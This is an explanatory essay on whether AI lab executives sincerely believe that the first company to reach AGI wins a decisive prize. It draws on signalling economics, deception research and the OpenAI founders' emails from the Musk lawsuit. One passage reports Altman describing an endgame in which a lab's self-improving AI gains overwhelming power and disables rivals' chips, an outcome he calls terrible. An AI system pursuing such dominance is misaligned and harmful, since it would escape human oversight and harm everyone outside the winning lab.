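# Do AI executives believe their claims of a decisive AGI prize? Conviction, strategy and how outsiders can tell

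## What is claimed, and the ways an executive can mean it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. A few companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Companies that train the most capable models are called frontier labs. Some of the people who run or finance these labs say that the first company to reach AGI will win a decisive prize, meaning a very large gain that goes mostly to one winner and remains unavailable to anyone who reaches AGI later.

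Nobody can check this claim yet, but making it is useful. A company that might win such a prize can ask investors for a great deal of money, and it can tell governments that slowing it down would only let somebody else win. So people have long asked whether the executives believe what they are saying.

Claims about AGI are hard to interpret partly because the term has several definitions. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, calls it a "slippery concept". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *AGI Hype*, an essay critical of the industry, compares this with a later, softer OpenAI wording that requires the systems only to be comparable to humans. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly used a third test, $100 billion in profits. An executive who says AGI is near could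 therefore be predicting what machines will be able to do or how much profit a company will make.

### Four claims in one

The decisive-prize claim has four parts: AGI is near, its value is enormous, whoever reaches it first keeps the lead, and one firm takes most of the value. A person can accept any of these and reject the next. Electricity, for example, was enormously valuable, but no single firm captured most of that value. Either of the last two parts could also be true without the other. A lab could stay ahead technically for ten years while its customers and chip suppliers got most of the value, or a latecomer could take most of the market, as Google did in web search.

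Executives often assert only the first two parts. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* that rival executives expect it sooner. These forecasts are about timing and leave open who profits.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has gone further and denied the fourth part. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview of February 2026, Amodei gave a 90% chance of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, with a 50/50 hunch that it would take only one to three. He found it hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. But he also said, "I don't think this field's going to be a monopoly." He compared it to cloud computing,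 where entry costs so much that three or four firms share the business at decent but unspectacular margins. He said monopolies such as Facebook's usually come from network effects, where a service becomes more useful to each user as more people join.

Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. He told shareholders in June 2025 that he wanted SoftBank to become the biggest platform provider for "artificial super intelligence" within ten years. Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top 'artificial super intelligence' platform provider* (2025) reports that he likened this aim to the position of the dominant technology platforms, with their "winner takes all" dynamic. Son and Amodei agree that the technology will be worth an enormous amount but disagree about who will get it.

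The third part, the lead that nobody can recover, usually rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A toy model shows when this would produce such a lead. Suppose lab A is six months ahead of lab B on the same path, and capability C grows at the rate dC/dt = kC^p, where k is a constant and p measures how strongly better AI speeds up the research. If p equals 1, growth is exponential and the ratio between the two labs' capabilities never changes. With a doubling every six months, A is twice as capable as B both today and in five years, and B can stay in business by charging less. If p is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1. The ratio keeps growing only if p is above 1. B is still six months behind, but A's progress in those six months eventually exceeds all the progress before them.

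So AI that helps with AI research gives lab A a decisive lead only if the help compounds faster than exponentially for long enough, B doesn't steal or rediscover A's methods, and the two labs don't both run short of chips. Amodei draws nearly the opposite conclusion from automated research. He told Patel that if AI models can themselves produce AI models, that ability might spread through the whole economy until there is "no moat around anything at all".

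Altman has described the runaway version, though as something to avoid. In October 2026 he described to OpenAI's staff three "endgames" for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* broke the story. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) says that report relied on two people who knew what he had said at the meeting. Altman preferred an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another endgame was a merger of the main labs. In the third, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), one developer builds AI that improves itself, gains overwhelming economic power and uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," Altman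 said. He also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors.

Altman said that such an outcome was possible, which is a much weaker claim than saying the first lab to arrive will get it. A company can also fear falling behind simply because customers would leave, so none of this has to be a confession.

Altman has also changed how he describes the finish line. In an interview discussed in *On Altman's Interview With Theo Von*, he said the companies were heading for "some finish line", perhaps a system that does its own AI research, perhaps one smarter than all humans together. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by* quotes him on another podcast, where he proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world that much, and that superintelligence is the next thing to define. If AGI has already gone by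 and several labs have it, then reaching it brought no decisive prize, and anyone who still believes in such a prize must expect it from a later milestone.

### A prize for a firm, a prize for a country

A country could gain a decisive advantage from AI even if no firm did, for instance if three or four American companies split the profits evenly. Amodei holds roughly this view. In the same interview in which he ruled out a monopoly, he said he expected one or more critical moments at which AI gives "some large advantage from the perspective of national security" to whichever country or coalition gets there first. His example was AI so skilled at cyberattacks that every rival's computers become transparent. He added that the other side is always catching up, and that he wants democracies to be in the stronger position when countries negotiate the rules.

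Writers on security make the national claim more starkly. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* criticises a book by the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie and co-authors, who assume that AGI will out-think and out-fight human beings and that states will therefore rush to have it first. The critique argues that the book contradicts itself, since it also describes AI as a destabilising force as dangerous to its creators as to its users; the winner could hardly count on keeping such a prize.

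People confuse the company and national versions of the claim, which helps companies that lobby against regulation, because a threat to the nation is more persuasive than a threat to market share. Altman has rejected both versions, saying in a keynote in India that concentrating AI in a single company or nation would be ruinous, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*.

### Five readings of one speech

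Harriet Blum, an invented chief executive of a frontier lab, tells a room of pension-fund managers, "Nobody will ever catch the company that gets to AGI first, and we are two years away." A week later, her chief scientist reports in a memo that rivals caught up within five months after each of the field's last four breakthroughs. Her response to the memo depends on how she meant the claim.

She may simply believe it. In that case she has reasons, she would hold the view if she ran a bakery, and the memo bothers her. Perhaps she answers that those breakthroughs came before AI could do research, which is a fair reply. But she can say what would change her mind, and if it turns up, the next speech is different. Altman presents himself as this sort of believer. He told Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that he thought before founding OpenAI, and thinks now, that building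 AGI and making it a force for good would be among the most impactful things anybody could do. (That covers the value of AGI. It doesn't touch the question of who keeps the lead.)

Or Blum may be lying. In that case, she concluded long ago that rivals always catch up, and she says the opposite because her audience has money to invest. She learns nothing new from the memo and worries only about who else has a copy. People who accuse her of lying tend to overlook that the charge requires her to have a settled view that the claim is false. Many people won't have a settled view on a question this uncertain.

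Such people may be bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. In *On Bullshit* he distinguished the liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to steer others away from it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care what is true. On this reading, Blum has never asked herself whether a lead would last, and she leaves the memo unopened. She uses the line because it works on pension funds, and she would tell a room of regulators that AI is a tool everybody will soon have. A Forbes profile of Altman, excerpted in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, contains a possible example. He told the magazine that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later explained, "I meant that as a spiritual statement, not a literal one." This may show indifference to the facts, but it is at least as likely that he spoke loosely, using a word with no fixed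 meaning, and then corrected himself, which people who are indifferent to the truth don't usually bother to do.

A fourth possibility is that Blum does believe the claim, but because it suits her. The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel argued that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others, since people who believe their own story don't show a liar's nerves or have to keep track of two versions. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole offer an account that doesn't involve deceiving others. A belief can make its holder feel good or keep her working, and she will discount bad news as long as the belief benefits her more than the mistakes it causes harm her. This Blum would pass a lie detector test. She reads the memo closely, notices that one of the four breakthroughs was a special case, and orders a second study. Had the memo said that rivals were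 falling behind, she would have forwarded it to the board within the hour. This uneven scrutiny is the mark of a motivated belief, but outsiders seldom see it because they see only the memo she forwards.

Finally, she may believe it a little. Say she puts 60% on AGI being near, 90% on its being enormously valuable if so, 30% on the first lab then keeping its lead, and 60% on one firm then taking most of the money. Together these give the whole claim a probability of about 10%. On stage she still says "nobody will ever catch" the winner. Her spending can be sensible even at 10%. If the prize is worth $10 trillion and her lab has a one in four chance of being the winner, the bet has an expected value of about $250 billion, and she will build data centres as a true believer would. The memo lowers her estimate from 10% to perhaps 6%, but she keeps building and gives the same speech.

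Some executives do acknowledge uncertainty in public. Amodei gave Patel percentages, and Altman told his audience in India that his forecast of early superintelligence within a few years could be wrong. Still, partial belief seems the easiest of the five to overlook, because executives who hold it sound as if they are exaggerating but act as if they are convinced.

These readings don't divide neatly into "they mean it" and "it's hype." Lying and indifference are both strategic rhetoric, talk that the speaker would produce without believing it. Motivated belief is sincere, even if the executive formed it for bad reasons. Partial belief is sincere about the possibility but misleading about the odds. An executive may also mean the four parts of the claim in different ways, as Blum would if he were certain that AGI is near but bluffing about the lead.

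### How labs fill up with believers

A lab can be full of people who believe something useful to it without anyone lying or fooling themselves. When Bloomberg asked Altman how OpenAI had recruited its first researchers, often for less money than competitors offered, he said, "The pitch was just come build AGI" (the interview is reproduced in pixelsham's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years*). He said the idea was so heretical at the time that it would "filter out 99% of the world". Taken literally, that means one able researcher in a hundred would have listened. If a lab hires only from that one per cent, everyone there will believe in AGI, but that doesn't make the arguments for it any stronger.

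Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, suggested in Barfield's *Startups and academics clash* (2025) that industry and universities disagree because people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to go and work at the companies pursuing them. In a survey by the main American association of AI researchers, published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up the current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The models have improved a lot since then, and the survey doesn't show who was right. But it is consistent with people having chosen industry or academia based on what they already believed, before they had much to gain from believing it.

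Investors also favour founders who expect a decisive prize. An outside director of SoftBank, explaining why the group was putting so much into OpenAI, wrote that the critical question was whether OpenAI could establish a "winner-takes-all" dynamic. An investor who thinks this way will pass over a founder who expects a modest share of a crowded market. But this selection is weaker evidence of founders' sincerity than it seems. A researcher who takes less pay to build AGI gives something up, while a founder can tell an investor about a decisive prize without giving up anything, so investors fund persuasive founders as well as sincere ones.

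### The quarrel over hype

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It objects that a milestone so abstract and absolute takes priority over everything else. For example, the emissions of data centres stop mattering if AGI will solve climate change, and perhaps governments need not fund science if AGI will make the discoveries. The promise of AGI also keeps money flowing into computing power, which entrenches the few companies that already have it.

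Most of this critique holds even if every executive is sincere, because the institute mainly asks whom the talk serves, and an executive can benefit from an honest belief as much as from a lie. The critique is weaker as evidence of bad faith, and it exaggerates in one place. The institute describes the companies as constantly asserting that AGI is "months or weeks away", but the same text later cites public claims of "as little as two years". According to Barfield, Amodei was saying in early 2025 that AGI could come as early as 2026. Those forecasts were bold, but they put AGI much further away than weeks.

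Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, comes closer to accusing the executives themselves. Businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off", he told Barfield. In his parody, the executive declares the technology so dangerous that only he can be trusted with it, and everyone else ends up dependent on him. The motive is real, but executives who believed their claims would have made the same investments and would need them to pay off just as badly. Kersting's point is stronger only where executives began making the claims after they had invested, or made them more insistently as the bills arrived.

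Lovely disputes a related charge, that the technology industry invented talk of human extinction by AI as advertising. Lovely argues that the fears are older than the companies. In February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, Altman publicly called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Lovely adds that many people who voice such fears have nothing to gain by it, and that the heads of the richest technology firms mostly dismiss the danger, which would be strange if talking about it helped sales.

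These arguments give the executives only limited support. The date of Altman's post is some evidence of sincerity, but less than it seems, because he wrote it in the year he was helping to set up OpenAI. Worried experts with no financial stake, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, show that an informed person can hold these views without being paid to. That makes it more likely that an executive holds them too, but doesn't prove it. The giants may be silent because a company with a profitable advertising or software business has customers to reassure, while a young lab has capital to raise, so the same story can hurt one and help the other. The largest gap is that Lovely defends the sincerity of executives' fear of AI, not of their belief in a decisive prize. Someone can be terrified of AI and still think, as Amodei does, that three or four firms will share the market.

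Several critics no longer treat sincerity as the issue. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, thinks the companies are chasing something that won't arrive, but says that the more he talks to sources connected to them, the more he believes futurist ideas really drive their behaviour. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* calls the evidence of a path to AGI flimsy, but says that the people worried about AI risk are "not full of cynics and frauds". The journalist Will Douglas Heaven, whose essay Mind Matters summarises, compares AGI to a conspiracy theory because its enthusiasts believe in it wholeheartedly. All three could be wrong about AGI, but they are right that conviction is not evidence for it, especially in companies that hired people for their conviction.

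The converse mistake, assuming that people don't believe a claim because they profit from it, is at least as common. A vaccine maker profits from saying that its vaccine works, and usually the vaccine works and the maker knows it. One reader of *AGI Hype* said that learning that dishonest people have an incentive to predict AGI did not change the reader's own view that it was imminent. *AGI Hype* grants that some industry leaders may be genuinely concerned, but concludes that it is impossible to present evidence on their intentions. That conclusion is too strong, because courts regularly decide what people intended from what they wrote to colleagues and what they did with their own money. What an executive says on a stage is weak evidence of belief, since someone who didn't believe it could say it just as easily, but executives also do things that would be against their interests if they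 didn't believe their claims.

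## How an outsider can test whether a claim is believed

Harriet Blum, the invented chief executive, told pension-fund managers that nobody would ever catch the first company to reach AGI. Saying so exposed her to no extra loss if she was wrong. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, and they have worked out how much a listener can learn from it.

### Why a pitch tells investors so little

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and picks a message to send. The receiver then picks an action that affects them both. The message itself doesn't affect either side's payoff, and the receiver can't check it, so how much it conveys depends on how closely the two sides' interests match.

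In an invented example, Blum has a private estimate of the chance of a decisive prize, and before she speaks her investors think every figure from 0 to 100% equally likely. They want to invest in proportion to her true estimate, but she wants them to invest as though it were 10 points higher. If they took her at her word, she would say 40% when she believed 30%. They would learn to subtract 10 points, she would add 10 more, and soon her exact figures would be uninformative.

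A vaguer message can still be believed, though. Suppose Blum tells them only "low" or "high", and they take "low" to mean anything up to 30% and "high" to mean anything above it. They act on the middle of each range, which is 15% or 65%. If her true figure is exactly 30%, she would like them to act on 40%, and 15% and 65% are each 25 points away from that. If her figure is below 30%, she does better by saying "low", and if it is above 30%, by saying "high", so she has no reason to mislead them about which range it is in.

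Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender in equilibrium always divides the scale into bands and reveals only which band the true value falls in. In the example, once Blum wants investors to overshoot by 25 points or more, a single band covers the whole scale, so her words carry no information.

A founder raising money often wants the larger investment whatever she believes. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes: if the sender and receiver of a message want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything, and if their interests are directly opposed, the receiver may as well ignore the message. Founders and investors are not directly opposed, since both gain if the company succeeds. But when they negotiate the share price, a founder who doubts the decisive prize wants a high valuation just as much as one who is sure of it. Both will say that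 nobody can catch the winner, so an investor who hears this learns little about whether the founder believes it.

### Why some acts tell them more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can identify able applicants when everyone claims to be able. In his example, less able workers produce 1 unit of value and able workers produce 2. A unit of schooling costs less able workers 1 and able workers only 0.5, because they find it easier. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Able applicants will enrol, because they spend 0.75 to earn 1 more, while less able applicants won't, because they would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. The employer can then correctly infer ability from schooling, even though the schooling in this example teaches nobody anything.

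Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives the same result. Below 1 everybody enrols and above 2 nobody does, so in either case the employer can't use the diploma to tell applicants apart. A signal therefore has to be less worthwhile for people who lack the trait than for people who have it, not just hard to send.

People who believe in a decisive prize and people who don't expect to get different returns from the same decision. A founder who turns down a billion-dollar offer for her shares gives up that money whether or not she believes in the prize, but she expects to be repaid many times over only if she does. A founder who spends a billion dollars of her investors' money on chips may come out ahead whether or not she believes in it.

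Spence also pointed out that an attribute can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. Similarly, an action can signal belief in some of the four parts of the decisive-prize claim and not in others. Refusing the billion suggests that the founder thinks AGI is valuable, and perhaps near, but it is weak evidence that she expects the first lab to keep its lead.

A reputation for honesty can sometimes make a claim credible without a costly signal. Spence confined his model to people who enter a market too rarely to build such a reputation, but labs raise money repeatedly and can build one. Still, the fear of being caught out restrains them less than it would a company forecasting next quarter's sales, because nobody can check who keeps the lead after AGI until somebody has built it, and by then the early investors will have paid.

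### How far one piece of evidence should move an outsider

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times as probable the evidence is if the speaker believes the claim as if she doesn't. An outsider multiplies the odds he started with by this ratio to get his new odds.

All the numbers in this example are invented. An analyst starts with even odds that Blum believes what she says. Blum then boasts on stage. A believer would do that with probability 0.9, and so would a non-believer who needed the money. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so the odds stay even and the boast is no evidence either way. Later a court releases a private email in which Blum tells her co-founder that second place will be worthless. The analyst estimates that a believer would have written such an email with probability 0.6 and a non-believer with probability 0.1. The ratio is now 6, so the odds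 become 6 to 1, and the probability that Blum believes the claim rises to 6/7, or about 86%.

The email is strong evidence because a non-believer would rarely write it. If Blum expected her emails to end up in court, the chance that she would write it without believing the claim might be 0.4, and the analyst should then raise his estimate only to 60%. Finding no such email in her whole mailbox would also be evidence. The probability of that result is 0.4 if she believes the claim and 0.9 if she doesn't, so his estimate would fall to about 31%. He shouldn't multiply by six again for a second email sent the same afternoon, since whatever prompted the first probably prompted the second.

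### Can the language itself give a liar away?

Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, looked for differences in how executives speak when they lie. They used 29,663 transcripts of American companies' quarterly earnings calls from September 2003 to May 2007, and labelled a call deceptive if the company later restated that quarter's accounts and the restatement looked serious. Under the loosest of their four definitions of serious, 13.56% of the chief executives' calls counted as deceptive. Under the strictest, which required an enforcement release from the securities regulator, 1.60% did.

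They then trained statistical models on counts of certain kinds of words and tested the models on calls held back from the training. The models did 6% to 16% better than a random guess. Deceptive executives made more references to general knowledge, such as "you know", and fewer to shareholder value. Deceptive chief executives also used extremely positive words more often and anxious words less often.

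That effect is real but much too small for judging one person. A detector that flagged 60% of liars and 40% of truthful speakers would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If 1.6% of speakers are lying, a flag raises the probability that a given speaker is lying from 1.6% to about 2.4%.

The method also transfers poorly to claims about AGI. Larcker and Zakolyukina assumed that chief executives and finance chiefs knew when the accounts were wrong. That is reasonable for last quarter's revenue, but no one knows the true value of the decisive prize. Researchers also need examples they can label as false. Restatements identify false accounts, but forecasts have no equivalent, and AI talk consists largely of forecasts. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *AI and Productivity* (2026), which covers about 490,000 earnings calls, reports that some 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity concerned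 future gains, against roughly three-quarters of other sentences about productivity. Superlatives wouldn't help either, because sincere AI executives also use plenty of them. And an executive who has talked herself into the claim isn't lying, so a test for deception wouldn't show that she is wrong.

So an outsider does better by comparing an executive's claim with what she says elsewhere, what she does, and what she stands to gain or lose. Seven such comparisons are useful.

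### Private words against public words

If Blum tells investors that the lead will be permanent and tells her co-founder the same week that rivals always catch up, she is lying or doesn't care what is true. Comparing what an executive tells different audiences exposes strategic rhetoric more directly than any other test, which is why court releases of old emails attract so much attention.

Agreement between an executive's private messages and public speeches is weaker evidence than conflict between them, because private messages are also written for an audience. An email to a star researcher may be meant to recruit them, and one to a co-founder may be meant to strengthen the sender's position in a dispute over control. The dates also matter, because an executive who expressed doubt three years before a speech may have changed her mind by the time she gave it.

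Outsiders also rarely see a fair sample of executives' messages. In a lawsuit, each side looks for the messages that help it, and a diligent lawyer searching 200,000 emails could probably find one in which even a firm believer wonders whether any of it will work. Such an email may therefore be weak evidence of disbelief, because a lawyer could be nearly as likely to find one from a believer as from a non-believer.

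### Consistency across audiences

Public statements are easier to obtain. Suppose Blum promises pension funds an unbeatable lead but assures a competition authority that any rival can catch up within months. If these statements conflict, she seems to be telling at least one audience something she doesn't believe. An outsider should check that they do, because she could believe both that rivals can easily catch up today and that they never will after AGI.

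Some companies appear to adjust their claims to the audience, which an analyst who reads only their annual reports will miss. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) studies "AI washing", the practice of exaggerating a company's AI work, largely among companies listed in China. It describes sophisticated firms that keep cautious wording in their binding annual reports and make bolder claims in promotional material, investor-day videos and social media. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) makes a similar point about firms that show restraint in writing and exaggerate in their slides.

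Consistency proves less than inconsistency. Reporters compare transcripts, so a careful liar uses the same script everywhere.

### Costly action

A lab can also spend money as if the claim were true. Scholars of international relations who study how governments make threats believable distinguish two kinds of cost. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes "sinking costs", where the money is gone whatever happens next, and "tying hands", where a commitment costs nothing unless the person who made it backs out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies these ideas to AI and adds costs that fall due in instalments and costs that the signaller can recover later. Data centres look like a partly recoverable cost, since a lab that lost faith in AGI could still rent out the chips.

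*AI Hype or Reality?* (Bass, Dueholm and colleagues, 2024) found that American executives were talking far more about AI on earnings calls without a similar rise in capital and research spending. That has changed. *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026) measured how positively public companies spoke about AI, and found that in the first three quarters of 2025 investment by the enthusiastic ones grew roughly 25 percentage points faster than investment by the rest. Nearly all of the enthusiastic companies' contribution came from the largest firms, mostly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

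This is good evidence that the largest companies believe AI is valuable, but poor evidence about whether they believe in a decisive prize. On the calls that Kalyani and Li quote, Alphabet and Amazon said they were spending to meet demand from cloud customers, which is an ordinary reason to build. Fear of losing customers to a rival would also explain the spending. On one reading of her speech, Blum gave the full claim a probability of only 10%, yet she still had strong reasons to build data centres.

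### The speaker's own money

Executives spend their shareholders' money more easily than their own, so their personal holdings are better evidence of what they believe. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) examines the holdings of chief executives at 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994.

Chief executives receive much of their pay as options to buy company shares at a fixed price. They can't sell the options, and their careers depend on the same company, so its failure would hurt both their wealth and their careers. Once the share price is well above the fixed price, a cautious executive should therefore exercise the options early and put the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classed an executive as overconfident if he ever held an option into its last year, usually the tenth, even though he could have exercised it by the fifth year at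 the latest. Of 661 chief executives, 85 did so.

Executives who held their options past a sensible point don't seem to have done so because of inside information. Malmendier and Tate compared their returns with what they would have earned by cashing in and buying the S&P 500 index. On average the executives didn't beat the index, and they came out ahead only about 46% of the time. A taste for risk could explain why an executive would keep options, but it doesn't easily explain why some also kept buying more shares. Laziness is also an unlikely explanation, since over two-thirds of the 85 executives had made other trades in the two years before the option's final year. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, a later study, checked the measure against detailed assessments of executives' personalities and found that those who held on had many of the traits psychologists associate with overconfidence.

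So personal holdings can reveal a belief, even a mistaken one. For the heads of AI labs, the evidence is harder to interpret. Shareholders in a private company can often sell only when the company arranges it, so keeping shares may not be a choice. An executive who expects a profitable quarter of a shared market, rather than a decisive prize, also has good reason to keep hers. A sale doesn't show much doubt, either. If Blum has $10 billion in her company and nothing else, she can sell $500 million of it and still have 95% of her fortune in the company. Large or repeated sales, made as soon as the rules allow, would be stronger evidence of doubt.

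According to the study, overconfident executives dislike issuing new shares to pay for investment because they think the market undervalues their company. An executive who was certain of winning a decisive prize should therefore hate selling shares to outside investors, yet frontier labs do this constantly. The labs can reasonably answer that they need the money to buy chips and would lose the race without them. But an executive who thought the shares were overpriced and was glad to find buyers could give the same answer.

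Malmendier and Tate also cite psychological research showing that people become overconfident about outcomes they are highly committed to, and a chief executive whose wealth depends on the company is committed to its success. A founder's stake may therefore have helped cause the belief it looks like evidence for.

### Legal liability

Companies can be punished for lying in some documents. American public companies must file a yearly report with the securities regulator, the SEC, and a company selling shares to the public for the first time must file a prospectus. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) notes that false or incomplete yearly reports can bring enforcement action, private lawsuits and even criminal charges. The SEC took 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2024 and obtained $8.2 billion in financial remedies. These filings fall between two extremes described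 in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*: talk in which people can lie without penalty, and disclosure in which they can keep quiet but can't lie.

If a bold claim from the stage is missing from the prospectus, someone at the company was unwilling to stand behind it, but that person may have been a lawyer rather than the chief executive. Lawyers draft prospectuses to prevent lawsuits, so they will delete claims that the chief executive sincerely believes but can't support, and they will list dangers that she doesn't expect. American law can punish a speaker for stating an opinion she doesn't hold, but someone has to prove that she didn't hold it.

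A company can also avoid liability by being vague. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, collected 26,279 passages about AI from S&P 500 companies' filings between 2017 and 2025, used a language model to classify them, and corrected the totals using a check of 1,000 passages. From 2017–2022 to 2023–2025, passages about AI became 6.3 times as frequent. Passages describing AI the company was using became only 3.3 times as frequent, so their share fell from 25.76% to 13.45%. Most of the growth was in general or unclear statements, with much less in plans or trials. Karasan doesn't treat this as deceit, because a general passage may describe a real risk and the text of a filing can't establish why the company wrote it. But a filing full of such passages gives an outsider few claims specific enough to expose the company to liability if they were false.

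### Statements against interest

People seldom say something that will hurt them unless they believe it. American courts admit some hearsay on that principle. If Blum told the same pension funds that second place would probably be nearly as profitable as first, she would be giving them a reason to pay less for her shares, so she would have little reason to say it unless she believed it.

A speaker's interests are hard to work out. Amodei's remark that AI won't be a monopoly might make Anthropic less appealing to investors who want a single winner, but it might also reassure customers who fear being locked in and governments that break up monopolies. A founder who tells her board that the lab is falling behind sounds candid, but she may be about to ask for a larger budget. An outsider should ask who would act on the statement, and whether the speaker would be worse off if they did. The best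 evidence of belief comes from statements that soon leave the speaker worse off with no obvious compensation, and these are rare.

### Change when incentives change

Suppose Blum's belief is sincere but motivated, meaning that she holds it because it suits her. Her private emails match her speeches. She tells every audience the same thing, builds the data centres, keeps her shares and signs the prospectus with a clear conscience. She may even say something that hurts her interests if it follows from her belief. An executive who reached the same belief by weighing the evidence would do all of this too, so the likelihood ratio between the two cases is close to 1 on each of the first six tests.

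An executive who believes the claim because of the evidence and one who believes it because it is useful behave differently only when the belief stops being useful. Suppose governments announce that they will take over any lab with an unbeatable lead. The technology hasn't changed, so the first executive still expects such a lead to last. The second begins to doubt it, pointing to how quickly rivals copy each other. Her reasons may be good, but the same reasons were available to her the year before.

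A liar would also change her story when her interests changed, probably faster than a sincere believer would, so the test works best alongside private records. If her public message changes and her private one doesn't, she was being insincere. If both shift towards the new interest while the evidence stays the same, motivated belief is the more likely explanation. It is hard to find a time when the evidence stays the same, though. A research breakthrough makes AGI look closer and also makes talk of AGI more profitable, so people who follow the evidence and people swayed by their interests become more confident together.

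*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) comes closest to running this test on a large scale. It compares what 721 American companies said about AI on earnings calls from 2016 to 2024 with how many AI specialists appeared in their employees' résumés. Companies that talked more about AI employed more of these specialists, but when a company began talking about AI more than it had before, it did not go on to hire more of them. A version presented in 2026 found that talk of AI rose sharply on calls held within a week of a company selling new shares. Hiring did not rise, and the stock market rewarded the talk roughly seven times as much as at other times. Executives whose pay depended most on the share price also began talking more about AI two quarters after ChatGPT appeared, without a matching increase in hiring.

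A company might sell shares to pay for an AI project, which would make the extra talk innocent, but the missing hires count against that explanation. Li's results are good evidence that executives' talk follows their incentives, but the results can't show whether the executives were lying or had persuaded themselves.

These findings apply less well to the frontier labs. Li left out technology companies, and he studied claims about a company's own AI work, which are much easier to check than claims about a decisive AGI prize. Labs also raise money so often that there is hardly a period without fundraising to use for comparison. An executive who resigns and sells her shares may offer a clearer before-and-after comparison. But if she later calls the decisive prize a fantasy, she may have changed her mind because she no longer had a financial stake in it, or she may have left because she had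 already changed her mind. Only something she wrote before she resigned could settle which.

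## OpenAI's private emails and Greg Brockman's journal, 2015–2018

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, started OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman (now its president), Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist for several years) and others. Musk later sued his co-founders, and the lawsuit made public the founders' emails and a journal that Brockman kept for himself. Outsiders rarely get to read what founders wrote privately before their AI lab was worth anything, and these records let them compare it with what the founders said in public.

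### How the papers came out

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Musk gave it about $38 million. He left the board in February 2018, and a year later OpenAI set up a for-profit arm. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk first sued in March 2024 and moved to a federal court a few months later. OpenAI responded by publishing some old emails in March 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) and more in December. The rest became public through the lawsuit, because each side could demand documents from the other and quote them in public filings. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* lists the emails in date order, and its compiler checked each one for accuracy.

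On 15 January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case before trial. Her order, available as FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, quotes Brockman's journal and says that his notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive Musk. At that stage a judge has to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the party resisting dismissal, in this case Musk, so she did not find that Brockman had deceived anyone. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* left out "could be read to" and reported her as writing that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive".

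The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. A fraud claim had survived the January order, but the jury never considered it, so jurors didn't have to decide whether Altman and Brockman had given assurances they didn't mean. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) lists the two claims that remained as breach of charitable trust, meaning misuse of money given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment.

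During the trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). The jurors didn't have to decide that, because on 18 May, after less than two hours, they found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Fortune (2026) notes that they applied a three-year limit and did not rule on the merits. Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that he would struggle, because when his time ran out is a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer.

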